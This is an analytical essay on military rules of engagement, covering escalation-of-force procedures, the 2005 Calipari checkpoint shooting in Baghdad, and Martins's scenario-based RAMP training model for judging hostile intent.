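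### Three hostages and a white flag

In December 2023 Israeli soldiers in Gaza killed three Israeli hostages who were under a white flag. The American definitions of hostile intent did not bind these soldiers, but the case is a severe test of the term because a white flag is about the clearest way in war to show that one has no hostile intent.

A soldier can explain away almost any peaceful sign if he expects deception. He can take a raised hand for a signal to an accomplice and a white flag for bait. Since a hidden weapon looks the same as no weapon, nothing an unarmed man does at a distance can then prove him harmless. A definition that lists only the signs of danger makes this worse, because it omits what should count against the soldier's suspicion.

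The law of war does give the soldier some guidance. One of the nine basic rules that Martins quotes from American army training is that soldiers do not harm enemies who surrender. A soldier can apply this rule to men under a white flag without knowing who they are. It protects a surrendering gunman, so it also protects a hostage seeking rescue, even if no drafter had imagined hostages walking up to their own army. This unforeseen case has a plain answer because the people who established the white flag as a sign made its meaning independent of anyone's reasons for using it.

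The rule gives that answer only if soldiers take the object to be a flag, and they might be unsure about a pale shirt on a stick.

### Whose reasonable belief

The standing rules forbid judging a sentry in hindsight, so nobody may blame him for not knowing that the round object was a potato. But investigators still have to decide whether his belief was reasonable given the facts he had, and their answer will depend on whom they imagine in his place.

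If they imagine the sentry exactly as he was, including his fears and how well he had slept, then whatever he sincerely believed will seem reasonable, and he could not misapply the rule. If they imagine an ordinary civilian, the standard may be too strict when the threat is a car bomb, which a civilian has never had to watch for, and too lenient when a civilian might panic at the sight of a pistol. The natural choice is a trained soldier in the same position, with the same information and a few seconds to act.

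Soldiers' understanding of "hostile intent" depends partly on the examples they meet in training. The soldiers of the 1-69 Infantry had practised with *vignettes*, short scenarios about checkpoints and patrols that showed how to tell hostile acts and hostile intent from innocuous civilian activity. Their instructors also took them through an earlier case in which soldiers had wounded a civilian who drove towards a checkpoint at high speed. A soldier from a unit that had practised only assaults on trenches would have interpreted the term using different examples. Martins quotes a brigade commander in Panama who would gladly have exchanged a rifle company for a company of military police well trained in the peacetime rules.

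The trained soldier is a poor standard if his training is bad, and investigators who came through the same schools may share its mistakes. The 119 findings in Gregory's reports are consistent with that, but also with many soldiers having made mistakes that a careful person could have made. Only the details of each case could distinguish these explanations.

A defender of the rules can reply that an objective standard remains, because "reasonable" does not mean "usual among soldiers". The court-martial that convicted Mowris, the soldier in Somalia, said his unit's use of warning shots was contrary to standards of due care, although his leaders had allowed it. A court can also consider how far away the car was, how fast it was moving and how long the sentry watched it, none of which depends on what soldiers generally think.

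American military law applies an objective standard to a related question, whether a soldier can be excused for following an unlawful order. At Lieutenant William Calley's court-martial for the My Lai massacre in Vietnam, the judge gave the members an instruction, quoted by Gualdoni, that a soldier loses this excuse if "a man of ordinary sense and understanding" would have known in the circumstances that the order was unlawful. The reviewing court upheld the instruction and warned that a purely subjective test would in practice abolish the restraints on which the laws of war depend. It is much easier to say what ordinary sense requires when the people killed are unarmed villagers, as in Calley's case, than when a car is approaching a barrier.

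The reply refutes the claim that hostile intent is whatever soldiers take it to be. But the standard is objective because other people can examine and correct a judgement, not because the definition settles each case. Officers who review a shooting have more time and information than the sentry had, but they too must decide what "imminent" and "reasonable" require in that case.

Reviewing officers can usually compare a case with earlier ones, but they could not do so with the empty self-driving taxi. The battalion's wording fits the taxi better than the phrase "hostile intent" does, because a machine can be capable of damage without wanting anything. But the wording refers to a threatening "force or individual", and an empty taxi is arguably neither. If a sentry destroyed one and the explosion killed a passer-by, witnesses could not testify to what trained soldiers normally do about driverless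 cars. The officers would have to work out how the sentry should have interpreted the taxi from earlier cases, all of which involved a driver.

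## Escalation of force and the shooting at Blocking Position 541

Officers who review a shooting have to work from what the driver did. A sentry can also signal to the driver while the car is still in front of him and see how the driver responds. Armies have made this a procedure called escalation of force.

### The lines and the four steps

In early 2005 the American 3rd Infantry Division, which was responsible for Baghdad, had a written checkpoint procedure that called for three lines across the road, listed in *Verbale Calipari*, the army's report on the Calipari shooting. In practice, soldiers signalled to a driver by the time he reached the Alert Line and fired warning shots if he drove on to the Warning Line. No car was to pass the Stop Line until they were ready to search it. If they had to shoot at a car, they were to aim for the engine before the driver.

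The battalion involved, the 1-69 Infantry, taught the order of these measures as "shout, show, shove, shoot." The words suit a crowd, where soldiers can shout at rioters to go home, show them a weapon, push them back, and shoot only if all of this fails. Soldiers cannot push back a moving car, so on the night of the shooting the words had other meanings. "Shout" meant shining a spotlight on the car, "show" meant pointing a green laser at the driver, and "shove" meant firing warning shots. "Shoot" meant firing to disable the car and then, if necessary, to kill.

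A recruit who knew only the four words would probably not have guessed that "shove" meant firing a machine gun into the grass. But the soldiers had all learned what to do at each word, so the regress of interpretations was not a problem for them. The people in the cars had to make sense of the soldiers' signals without any such briefing.

### What a driver's response shows

Escalation of force began as a way of limiting force against people whom soldiers had already recognised as a threat. In Iraq soldiers also used it to find out whether there was a threat, and the battalion's instructors taught it as a way to "properly discern hostile intent". The two uses conflict, because a soldier who must recognise hostile intent before starting the procedure cannot use the procedure to recognise it. By 2007 American soldiers in Iraq carried a card with instructions to use escalation of force, when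 time allowed, to determine whether hostile intent existed, yet instructors still taught them to begin only after they had seen it. The conflict disappears if soldiers signal to every approaching car, since a sign or a light is not force and a sentry needs no evidence against a driver to use one.

The signal produces evidence because an attacker is more likely than a harmless driver to ignore it. How much evidence it produces depends on how much more likely:

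odds of an attack after the driver ignores the signal = odds before × (share of attackers who ignore it ÷ share of harmless drivers who ignore it)

Suppose that one car in 10,000 carries a bomber, that every bomber drives on when signaled to stop, and that one harmless driver in a hundred misses or misunderstands the signal. A sentry who shot everyone who drove on would kill about a hundred harmless drivers for each bomber he stopped. If a clearer signal cut the misunderstandings to one in a thousand, he would kill about ten. These numbers are invented, but whatever the real ones are, the signal's value as a test depends on how often harmless drivers fail to stop, which a sentry cannot learn from his orders.

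Four signals in quick succession may be little better than one at resolving this difficulty, because a harmless driver who misses the first may miss the rest for the same reason. If one harmless driver in a hundred missed the spotlight and one in a hundred independently missed the laser, only one in 10,000 would miss both. But a driver who misses the spotlight because he is talking on the phone will probably miss the laser too, and one who does not know what a light from the roadside means will not understand a second light either.

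The test can also miss attackers, because a bomber who knows the procedure can slow down and comply until he is close enough. At a checkpoint, the search is meant to catch him. Soldiers at a blocking position turn every car away, so they do not need to know who he is as long as he turns round at a safe distance.

### How a driver reads a warning

Like Wittgenstein's sign-post, a spotlight guides only people who are used to such signals. A driver may take a dazzling light ahead for an accident, a robbery or a checkpoint. Even if he takes it for a checkpoint, he may not know whether to creep forward and wait or to turn round, and the right response at a blocking position is different. After Calipari's death, the American investigators proposed a "Road Closed – Do Not Enter" sign for blocking positions and a sign with an instruction to proceed slowly and follow directions for checkpoints.

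Warning shots are even harder to interpret. A soldier who fires into the grass means "stop", but the driver hears gunfire, may not know where it comes from, and cannot tell whether the shot was meant to miss. Driving away fast is a sensible response to gunfire, but from the barrier it may look just like an attack. A warning shot can therefore raise the share of harmless drivers who fail the test.

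The Mowris case shows how soldiers can mislead themselves in this way, although it involved a foot chase rather than a checkpoint. Martins recounts it from the trial record. On the morning of 14 February 1993, Specialist James Mowris's platoon was sweeping a Somali village for weapons. During a pause, the platoon leader saw two men running between the buildings of an abandoned military compound and ordered his soldiers to chase them. He and a sergeant fired into the air to make the men stop. Mowris followed one of them, Osman Asir, into some bushes and fired what he called "a warning shot in the dirt". Asir died. The court-martial heard ballistic and medical evidence, and another soldier testified that Mowris had admitted killing Asir. The court-martial convicted Mowris of negligent homicide, but the commander with authority over the case later set the conviction aside.

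Whatever made the two men run at first, the shots gave them a much stronger reason to keep running. The soldiers had already treated flight as suspicious, and if they took continued flight as confirmation, they were relying on behavior they had helped cause. The panel's criticism of the warning shots concerned the initial step of treating flight as suspicious. More detailed written rules would not have helped Mowris, because his platoon had not trained on the rules higher headquarters had issued and did not understand them, and the soldiers could see their own leaders firing warning shots.

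Six months later, a sentry guarding a base at night spotted a shadow that he took for a child. He had orders to keep everyone from coming through the barbed wire. He fired a warning shot and then a shot aimed at the legs. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) includes the ruling on his case in its casebook. According to the ruling, the guard at the next post, who had a night-vision glass, did exactly the same and had interpreted the orders in the same way. Their agreement is good evidence that the orders were clear to the guards, but not that a child at the wire would have known what a warning shot required.

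American army texts partly addressed the driver's side. A field manual advised soldiers to put a checkpoint where drivers could see it, and listed signs in English and the local language among the things that strengthen it. The procedures of the brigade above the 1-69 Infantry suggested placing warning signs at least a hundred metres in front, a distance a driver at fifty miles an hour covers in about four and a half seconds. In October 2003, Human Rights Watch had urged the army to use lights and large signs in Arabic, provide interpreters, and run a public campaign teaching Iraqis how to behave at checkpoints. A written sign has an advantage over a spotlight because most drivers can already read but would have to learn on the spot what a spotlight means.

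### Costs to soldiers and benefits to civilians

Many soldiers object that each warning takes time they may need to save their lives. An article published by the U.S. Naval Institute (2005) made a strong version of this complaint against restrictive rules in general. In the spring of 2004, American troops in Iraq had permission to attack members of designated insurgent groups at will, but many units, including marines at Fallujah, added tighter rules of their own. The article called these additions "unnecessarily dangerous and tactically foolish". The objection is a good one against requiring a soldier to warn a man he has already recognised as an insurgent, but escalation of force does not require this. It is weaker at a roadblock, where the soldier does not know who is in the car.

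Soldiers are also allowed to skip the warnings when an attack is obvious. But the word "escalation" can mislead them into thinking that each measure has to fail before they may try the next. Before he can apply the procedure, a sentry also has to judge whether there is time for a warning.

A sign or barrier further up the road protects both sides by giving the driver longer to stop and the soldiers longer to watch him, but somebody has to walk out and put it there. The soldiers who shot Calipari thought laying wire exposed them to extra risk, and had found that drivers could not see it at night even with chemical lights attached. For a position that will last ten minutes, the risk of setting out obstacles may be greater than the risk they prevent.

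Evidence that the procedure saves civilians is encouraging but limited. Casualties at American checkpoints and around convoys in Iraq were high in the spring and summer of 2005, and that year the command there issued new guidance on using escalation of force to assess possible threats. The army reported a large and immediate fall in civilian casualties. It attributed this to soldiers discovering, when they signalled first, that most of the people they had suspected were harmless, as one would expect from the odds. But a before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of the guidance from that of other changes, such as drivers learning to keep away from American vehicles. The reported fall is also somewhat hard to reconcile with the figure of one civilian killed or wounded a day, which Peace Science Digest dates to 2006 and 2007.

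Instructors were teaching a version of the procedure in Afghanistan by 2007. It clearly did not stop soldiers from shooting harmless people, since General McChrystal remarked in 2010 on the harmless people his forces had shot there. It may still have prevented many such shootings, but his remark is not enough to estimate how many.

### Eighty minutes on a ramp

Calipari died before the new guidance was issued. On the evening of 4 March 2005, bad weather kept the American ambassador from flying, so his convoy had to use Route Irish, the road between central Baghdad and the airport. A company of the 1-69 Infantry received orders to close four of the road's entry ramps while he passed. Two of the company's soldiers had died in a bomb attack at a nearby checkpoint two nights earlier. At about half past seven, Second Lieutenant Nicolas Acosta took charge of the ramp at Blocking Position 541, with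 six other soldiers and two armoured Humvees.

The division, brigade and battalion each had written procedures for checkpoints, but none had any for blocking positions. The army regularly used blocking positions when armoured buses carried embassy staff to and from the airport at night, so this case was not unforeseen in the sense that matters here. The task was routine, and procedures that covered it would have been easy to write. The copy of the report that contains these findings appeared on a private blog, but other accounts support it. Human Rights Watch quoted the same sentences about the missing guidance and training soon after the Pentagon released the investigation. It treated the different units' procedures as a single document, but that does not affect this point because none of them covered blocking positions.

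The soldiers had learned their method in February from the departing unit, 4-5 Air Defense Artillery. They watched its soldiers close the ramps and then did it themselves under supervision. This training was narrow, though Human Rights Watch went too far in calling them untrained. The departing unit parked a vehicle by the last concrete barrier, used a spotlight and a laser to make drivers turn round, and put up no signs. It normally held a position for ten to fifteen minutes. According to the investigators, the new soldiers practised the method only during bus runs after the curfew.

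Each part of the method made sense for closing a ramp for a few minutes after curfew. Baghdad's curfew began at eleven, so few drivers would come up the ramp after that, and those who did should not have been there. At ten to nine, drivers were allowed on the road and had no reason to expect that soldiers had closed it. The bus runs were compatible with two rules: use this method whenever you close a ramp, or use it only when you close one briefly after curfew. On 4 March the company followed the first, and there is no sign that anyone had ever had to choose between them. The handed-down practice failed here, and even one line explaining why the old unit did without signs might have helped.

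The battalion required signs at checkpoints, but about twenty-five had been in storage since the middle of February, waiting to be altered. Some read "Stay back 100 meters or you will be shot", and soldiers were meant to cover the last part with tape. The others told drivers to stop and wait until someone called them forward. This was the wrong instruction for a blocking position, though a driver who obeyed it would still have stopped.

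Three concrete barriers already stood on the ramp, and the soldiers thought they met the battalion's requirement for obstacles. The barriers did not form a zigzag, so they did not force drivers to slow down. Acosta chose a concrete bridge support as the Alert Line and a lamp post as the Warning Line. The soldiers knew what these landmarks meant, but drivers would not have recognized them as lines.

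The ambassador's convoy left at about 7:45 and had reached the gate of its destination by 8:10. The escort unit was new to the area. Its duty officer relied on an internet telephone link that failed, and he did not try the radio. Captain Michael Drew, the company commander, asked at least twice whether he could reopen the ramps, because he feared that soldiers who stayed in one place for more than fifteen minutes would attract an attack. At 8:30 headquarters told him that the convoy would come through in about twenty minutes. When the Italians' car appeared, Acosta's men had been on the ramp for eighty minutes and were still waiting for the convoy, which had arrived forty minutes earlier.

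The order to hold the ramp was clear, and the soldiers obeyed it. The failure was in the information about where the convoy was. Requiring the escort to report its arrival by a second channel if the first one failed might have helped. A rule that a block lapsed unless headquarters renewed it would not have, because headquarters did renew it. The investigators recommended a written procedure for the bus runs, which until then had none.

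### Four steps in six seconds

Specialist Mario Lozano manned the machine gun on the vehicle blocking the ramp. He also held the spotlight, as the departing unit's gunners had. Nobody had trained him or the others specifically to work both at once. The soldiers had turned back between fifteen and thirty cars that evening, and no car had gone more than a few metres past the Alert Line.

At about ten to nine, Lozano saw a car roughly 140 metres away. Andrea Carpani, an Italian intelligence officer, was driving and talking on the telephone to a colleague at the airport. Calipari was in the back with Giuliana Sgrena, a journalist whose release from kidnappers he had just secured. Lozano judged that the car was doing more than fifty miles an hour. At exactly fifty, it would have reached him in 6.3 seconds. The table gives the distances the investigators measured and the time the car would have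 taken to reach each point at fifty miles an hour.

| Point | Distance from the gunner's vehicle | Time after he first saw the car |
|---|---|---|
| First sight | about 140 m | 0 |
| Alert Line | 119 m | 0.9 seconds |
| Warning Line | 83 m | 2.6 seconds |
| Gunner's vehicle | 0 | 6.3 seconds |

According to *Verbale Calipari*, Lozano put the spotlight on the car before it reached the Alert Line, and the gunner on the second vehicle pointed his laser at the windscreen when it did. Lozano also shouted, which the investigators called fruitless. At the Warning Line, still holding the spotlight in his left hand, he fired two to four rounds into the grass with his right. He then dropped the light, swung the gun round and fired at the front of the car with both hands. The firing lasted about four seconds from first round to last. Eleven rounds hit the car. Calipari died a few minutes later, and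 Sgrena was wounded.

At that speed, soldiers following the procedure could hardly have distinguished a bomber from a driver who did everything right. Suppose that Carpani had noticed the spotlight at 140 metres, understood it at once and taken a second and a half to brake, as a surprised driver might. He would have covered 34 metres before he began to slow down and, on a wet road, roughly another 50 before he stopped, about 25 metres past the Warning Line. By then Lozano would have been shooting at the car. To stop before the line, Carpani would have had to be driving at less than about 40 miles an hour.

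Three weeks later a radar operator measured the traffic at the same place. On a dry road, cars crossed the Alert Line at an average of 44 miles an hour in one sample and 46 in the other. Carpani may have been driving faster than the drivers who turned back, but not much faster than people normally did there. The cars that stopped in time were probably going much more slowly, or a gunner had lit them from further away. Many of them screeched their tyres. The soldiers had seen the lights work on all fifteen to thirty earlier cars that evening, but the lights may still have reached those drivers almost too late.

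More detailed written rules would have helped here. The division's checkpoint procedure already called for warning signs far enough away for drivers to react. A rule for blocking positions could have required either enough distance between the first signal and the first shot for a car at the road's usual speed to stop, or a sign further up the road. Drafters could have worked out the distance with simple arithmetic, without foreseeing Carpani, his phone call or the rain.

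The inherited practice also failed in its use of the spotlight. The gunner had to drop the light to aim his weapon, so the first signal ended just when the driver most needed to understand it. The company commander had added the second Humvee for protection, and the laser had gone to its gunner, but the gunner in the first Humvee still had to handle both the spotlight and the weapon. The investigators recommended that the army reconsider giving one man both jobs.

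### The American and Italian findings

The two governments published separate reports in early May 2005. Arie compared them for the *Christian Science Monitor* in *Dueling views of the Sgrena shooting*. Her account of the American report gives the same distance, speed and number of cars turned back as the online copy. The table sets out the main disagreements.

| Question | American report | Italian report |
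|---|---|---|
| Speed | About 50 mph at the Warning Line, faster than any other car that evening | About 43 mph, and slowing from 1,200 m away, according to Carpani and Sgrena |
| Warnings | Light signals and shouts, then warning shots | Lights and gunfire only seconds apart, according to Carpani |
| The roadblock | No signs on the approach; the soldiers thought the barriers were enough | No elementary precautions to warn drivers |
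| The soldiers | Briefed on the rules every day, with over 1,000 traffic controls behind them | Tense and inexperienced, with some reactions probably instinctive |
| The scene afterwards | Soldiers moved the car to clear the road | Nobody marked where it had stopped, and duty logs were destroyed |

The American investigators' figures for the car's speed are hard to reconcile. They found that the car crossed the Warning Line at about fifty miles an hour, that Carpani did not brake until bullets struck it, and that it stopped 45 metres beyond the line. Lozano must have needed at least a second to fire the warning burst, drop the light and swing the gun, and in that second the car would have gone 22 metres. It would then have had to stop in the remaining 23 metres, which is harder braking than most cars can manage on a dry road. Either the car was going more slowly, or the shooting began earlier,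 or the investigators misplaced the stopping point, which they had to reconstruct from photographs. A speed of about forty miles an hour would fit better. The Italian investigators noted that the soldiers' estimates ranged from fifty to eighty and suspected that emotion had affected them.

The dispute about speed matters more for judging Carpani than for judging the procedure. At forty miles an hour he would have had 3.2 seconds between the first light and the warning shots instead of 2.6, which is still very little time for a driver who was on the phone and believed the road was open.

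The reports also disagree about what Carpani did when he heard the shots. An American sergeant who spoke to him in Spanish, their only common language, reported that he had panicked at gunfire from somewhere and sped up to reach the airport. The Italians replied that he had been in no hurry and that the sergeant had misunderstood him. If the sergeant was right, the warning shots caused the conduct they were supposed to test for. If the Italians were right, Carpani had hardly any time to respond to the lights before the firing began. On either account, his driving on was poor evidence that he meant to attack.

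The American investigators concluded that Lozano had complied with the rules of engagement, and recommended that the army discipline none of the soldiers. The Italians found fault mainly with the roadblock and the state of the men. Both conclusions can be true. Lozano followed the steps he had learned, in order, and the car failed each one. But the people who arranged the steps left so little time between them that a car's failure was weak evidence of a threat. The thousand traffic controls do little to rebut the Italian charge of inexperience, because the soldiers' experience was mostly of checkpoints and the company had been on the airport road only since 15 February.

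The Americans pointed out that prior coordination might have prevented the shooting. The Italian general waiting at the airport had told his American aide that it was "best if no one knows" about Sgrena's arrival, and the aide took this as an order not to tell anyone. Arie quotes the Italian reply that before the curfew nobody had to report their movements, and that requiring it would be "equivalent to admitting that roadblocks are intrinsically dangerous". The Americans were probably right that a telephone call would have saved Calipari. But the Italians had the stronger argument about the roadblock, because other drivers on that road had no general who could call ahead for them.

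Many of the American recommendations were for more written rules and better equipment. They included separate procedures for blocking positions, standards for using spotlights and lasers, and sirens and rotating lights to replace the spotlight. The investigators also wanted soldiers to have spike strips and temporary speed bumps, which would slow a car even if its driver had not understood the warnings. These measures would help at the next blocking position, but Acosta could not have learned from them when a fifteen-minute task had become a different task that needed a different arrangement. He and his staff sergeant were worried about how long they had been there. Shortly before the car appeared, they were standing with their backs to the ramp while the staff sergeant tried to find out how much longer they would have to stay.

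## What trained interpreters add to a written rule

The soldiers at Blocking Position 541 had learned their method by copying another unit, and in that training they never had to decide what to do if the task changed. Martins, then an army lawyer, argued in 1994 that soldiers gain more from practice in making decisions than from better-written rules. Much of his article is a plan for giving them that practice.

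### Legislating and training

Martins thought the American army tried to control shooting the way a legislature controls citizens, and he called this the *legislative model*. Headquarters issued written rules, soldiers had to consult and interpret them, and lawyers prosecuted some of those who broke them. The model works tolerably well for taxes, because a business executive who wants to deduct a gift to charity can read the rules, ask a lawyer which of two readings is right, and look up court judgments before signing anything.

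The model also appeals to commanders. A commander can write a rule in any crisis and fit it closely to the operation, and writing one makes him look as if he is doing something. But a sentry has none of the executive's advantages. An eighteen-year-old rifleman got his orders through many layers of command and had no lawyer at hand to ask what they meant.

Rules also multiply, because commanders have many reasons to add one and few to withdraw one. In Vietnam, the army was supposed to give every new arrival seven information cards. After the 1968 My Lai massacre, several men told the official inquiry that they had put their cards in their pockets unread and never learned what was on them.

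Martins gave most weight to stress. He cited psychological findings that people can hold only five to nine items in working memory, and that under stress they fall back on familiar patterns, called *schemas*. If a soldier has trained only to attack the enemy, that may be the one rule he remembers when a car comes up the road, even if a lawyer told him about hostile intent the week before.

Under the *training model* that Martins proposed, every soldier would learn the same few standing rules well before any operation and apply them in one scenario after another while instructors marked his decisions. A commander who needed something different for a mission would add to the standing rules in a fixed format instead of writing new ones. The army already taught other skills this way. Soldiers learned a six-letter memory word for clearing a jammed rifle and practised until the movements were automatic.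 Junior officers learned five things to consider when planning, such as the terrain and the time available, and got better at weighing them by writing many orders and seeing how they worked out.

### The four RAMP rules

Martins arranged his standing rules under the word RAMP:

- Return fire. A soldier may always answer a hostile act with necessary force, and he must aim.
- Anticipate attack. He may use force first only if he sees clear indicators of hostile intent.
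- Measure the force. If he has time, he uses no more than he needs to protect lives and accomplish the mission.
- Protect only human life, and property that his commander has designated, with deadly force.

The rule on anticipating attack comes with six questions, which soldiers already knew as a format for reporting enemy sightings: how many people there are, what they are doing, where they are, whether they belong to an organised force, how soon they could reach the soldier and what weapons they have. The rule on measuring force comes with seven steps, from a spoken warning to a shot meant to kill, and the soldier may skip the early ones if the danger grows quickly.

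These add up to seventeen items, far more than the five to nine that Martins said a person can hold in mind. He could reply that a soldier need not hold them all at once, because each memory word is a cue for its own list. Experiments would be needed to find out whether this works for a frightened person.

Commanders could supplement any of the four rules. If an enemy force had been declared hostile, Martins would add this to the second rule, while RAMP would still govern how soldiers treated civilians and prisoners. He also wanted each division to have three alert levels that set how ready its soldiers had to be.

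Martins did not expect RAMP to settle every case. He quoted another military lawyer, W. Hays Parks, who thought rules of engagement could draw only one clear line, which an opponent crosses by firing first. Anything short of that needs judgement, and Martins meant RAMP's other rules mainly as standards for instructors to use in assessing that judgement.

### A sniper near the camp

In the first of Martins's training scenarios, a soldier is walking from dinner to his tent on the outskirts of a small island's capital. His unit has come to evacuate American citizens and has met no local resistance so far. His rifle is unloaded, as his commander ordered, but he is carrying four full magazines. He sees a man about 150 metres away, partly hidden by plants, aiming a weapon towards him. The man fires, hits the ground a few feet from the soldier and takes aim again. Three women are standing about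 a hundred metres from the gunman.

The soldier may return fire with aimed shots while he reports the attack. He does not need the six questions about hostile intent, because the gunman has already shown it by shooting. Aimed rifle fire is proportionate to the threat, and a warning would be pointless. But the commander would break the third rule if he called in mortar fire, because it could kill the women. The fourth rule allows deadly force because lives are in danger. The soldier has to load his rifle before he can fire, however, and will lose some of the seconds that the sentry on Post 7 lost in Beirut.

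The answer is easy, but an instructor can make the scenario harder by changing one fact, so that the man is aiming but has not yet fired. The soldier must now decide under the second rule, and most of his answers to the six questions suggest an attack. The instructor could then add the complication from Panama, that others had aimed before without firing, and a platoon could argue about it in a classroom before anyone had to decide it at the wire.

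Martins could not have included an empty self-driving taxi in 1994, but his marking guide covers cases like it. A soldier passes one of its twelve measures by recognising that hostile intent is unclear and holding his fire while he keeps or looks for a secure position. A sentry who had practised this might step behind a concrete barrier and let the taxi hit it, without first deciding whose intent counted. He could do this only if he recognised the taxi as an unclear case and had a barrier nearby.

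### What practice adds to the four sentences

RAMP is itself a short text, and people can read its sentences, like any others, in more than one way. Memorising a rule does not remove this difficulty, though Martins's contrast between the "external rules" of the legislative model and the "internal principles" of his own might suggest that it does. A soldier can misapply a sentence he knows by heart as easily as one on a card, just as Wittgenstein's pupil can misapply an order he repeats to himself. Martins seems to have seen this, since he wrote that the RAMP rules "can be of no use in molding judgment without practice".

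In training, an instructor puts the soldier in a situation, lets him act, and then corrects him. After enough exercises with vehicles, the soldier responds to the next one without first asking what "hostile intent" means. This is much like Wittgenstein's way of grasping a rule without interpreting it. Correction also keeps the response from being a mere reflex, because the soldier learns that what he did can be wrong and often learns why. If an instructor tells him that the mortar fire was wrong because of the women, he can use that reason when he considers throwing a grenade beside a bus, even if his training never included a bus.

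Two soldiers could pass every training scenario and still disagree about how the rule applies to the next car, so training does not defeat the argument from underdetermination. But training teaches them to give reasons when they disagree, which someone outside the platoon can examine.

### Who corrects a soldier

Some ways of correcting soldiers only change what they do, while others also involve a judgement about what the rule required. The table separates these two functions.

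| Means | How it shapes conduct | What it establishes about the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Exercise | Repetition builds habits | Whether an answer meets a standard set beforehand |
| Legal adviser | Advises commanders before an operation and helps to write scenarios | An opinion, which a commander may reject |
| After-action review | Soldiers explain their decisions and hear how others saw the same event | What the leaders think a soldier should have done |
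| Investigation | Soldiers expect someone to examine their shots | A finding on one shooting, which a commander may accept or reject |
| Court-martial | Soldiers fear punishment | Whether a soldier committed a crime |

The after-action review is the most useful of these for teaching judgement because a leader can ask soldiers for their reasons, which nobody can stop to do during an exercise. Martins imagined a leader asking a soldier afterwards what he had been thinking when he shot a guerrilla dressed as a priest. A soldier who fired because he had seen a rifle under the robe understands the rule better than one who fired because he distrusted priests, even though both shot a guerrilla.

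Courts-martial have the most authority, but they usually don't decide whether a soldier followed his rules of engagement, so an acquittal does not show that he did. Because rules of engagement are policy, a soldier can face trial for breaking one only if a commander has made it a lawful, punishable order. A killing may also be lawful even though the shooting broke a commander's rule, as a dissenting judge pointed out in a case from Panama.

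Two cases from Mogadishu show what we can learn from decisions about real shootings. On 2 February 1993, a Somali youth grabbed Gunnery Sergeant Harry Conde's sunglasses as Conde rode through the city in a vehicle. Conde fired buckshot from a grenade launcher and injured two youths. Two days later, a boy carrying what looked like a small box ignored warnings and ran up behind Sergeant Walter Johnson's vehicle. When the boy put his arm into the back, Johnson shot and killed him. Johnson's unit had received reports of adults giving grenades to children, but nobody recovered the box.

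Both marines had the same rules. A court-martial rejected Conde's claim of self-defence and convicted him of assault, while an investigating officer found that Johnson had acted appropriately, and the commander dismissed the charges. A soldier who compares the two cases learns that losing his sunglasses is not one of the "threats of attack" mentioned on the card, but that an unknown object someone pushes into his truck may be. He could not easily have learned this from the card's text.

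Many soldiers in Somalia did not get to make this comparison. The command did not explain the cases, perhaps because lawyers could have accused it of influencing the trials, and soldiers assumed the worst. After Mowris's conviction, some hesitated to fire even when someone was shooting at them. A colonel who commanded there said this took weeks to work through. The prosecutions fitted a rule against shooting thieves or people running away, but they also fitted a rule that any soldier who shoots will go to court. Without an explanation, a verdict is one more example that soldiers can interpret in different ways. Martins wanted to solve this by turning court cases into training scenarios that included the facts.

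In *Honor, not law* (Armed Forces Journal, 2012), the navy lawyer Gabriel Bradley puts less faith in punishment and legal instruction. He writes that law is fairly good at sorting out the aftermath of an incident but poor at producing ethical conduct. Soldiers often told military lawyers that they would rather be "judged by 12 than carried by six". Somalia suggests that prosecution can strongly affect conduct, but this does not refute Bradley, because prosecution there made soldiers hesitate without showing them when to shoot.

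Bradley, following Aristotle, thought that people become virtuous through long habit under guidance suited to each person. He argued that teaching marines more law would not have prevented the killing of 24 Iraqi civilians at Haditha in 2005, because the marines lacked discipline and a sense of honour. That may be right about soldiers who know a rule and break it, but it does not help an honourable sentry who is unsure whether a slowing car is a threat.

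### Evidence that training works

Martins supported his plan with theories of learning and examples from history but did not test it. Warner and colleagues measured the effects of a related kind of training in *Effectiveness of Battlefield-Ethics Training During Combat Deployment* (*Lancet*, 2011). Seven to eight months into a fifteen-month deployment, leaders in an American infantry brigade in Iraq showed their soldiers film clips and led discussions about them. The researchers surveyed 397 randomly chosen soldiers before the training and another 421 three months after it.

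The share who admitted to damaging or destroying private property unnecessarily fell from 13.6% to 5.0%. The share who would report a comrade for mistreating a civilian rose from 36.0% to 58.9%. There was no untrained brigade for comparison, so a change in the fighting could have caused some of the difference. Soldiers who had just heard their leaders condemn such conduct may also have been less willing to admit to it. The survey did not measure how well soldiers told attackers from harmless people.

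Other evidence is weaker. *Law of War at the Lowest Tactical Level* (Collier, 2019) paraphrases an account that Colonel Mike Brooks gave fifteen years after the 2003 battle of Nasiriyah, where he commanded a company of marines. The enemy wore civilian clothes, and people who were plainly not fighting moved among them. Brooks said that few of the marines had seen combat before, and that lawyers had done a great job of turning the rules of engagement into scenario drills. His account shows that at least one commander found such drills valuable, but it includes no count of mistaken shootings and no comparison with marines who had not done the drills.

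Lawlor and Lawlor (1999), in *Setting the Standard*, a report for the army's research institute, proposed a fixed test for peacekeepers. It relied heavily on studies of police officers in life-threatening situations. A soldier would ask whether the threat had the ability to cause harm, whether it had the opportunity, and whether he or a comrade was at risk of injury. If all three answers were yes, he could use deadly force. The test would stay the same on every mission, whereas commanders could supplement RAMP.

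This would settle the case of the empty taxi, because none of the three questions is about intent. But a car with failed brakes or the lost commuter's car could also meet the standard. The standard is easier to remember than RAMP, partly because it omits the question about intent, which protects harmless drivers. The report did not test whether soldiers who learned the standard made better decisions.

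None of this work tests whether training helps in unforeseen cases. Researchers could teach two groups the same rules, have only one group practice on scenarios and receive correction, and then test both on situations that neither course covered. A panel would have to agree beforehand on the best response to each situation and explain why, since otherwise the study could measure only whether participants agreed with one another.

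### How training goes wrong

Soldiers' schemas can keep them from seeing the facts. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. Martins cites this as an example of *scenario fulfilment*, in which people under stress see what they are prepared to see and ignore whatever does not fit. This is a serious problem for training that relies on repeated scenarios. If half the trucks in a sentry's exercises carry bombs, he may learn to expect a bomb in any truck that does not stop, though in most places nearly all such trucks are harmless. Instructors can reduce this danger by including many scenarios in which nothing happens.

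Training can also fail when a soldier is afraid. Lawlor and Lawlor thought that untrained people tend to dwell on their vulnerability until they panic, while trained people quickly turn to what they can do. But they also described how anyone facing a deadly threat may focus on it so closely that they stop noticing other sights and sounds. A sentry watching a car's front wheels might not see the driver lift his hand, and then practice in weighing evidence won't help him take the gesture into account.

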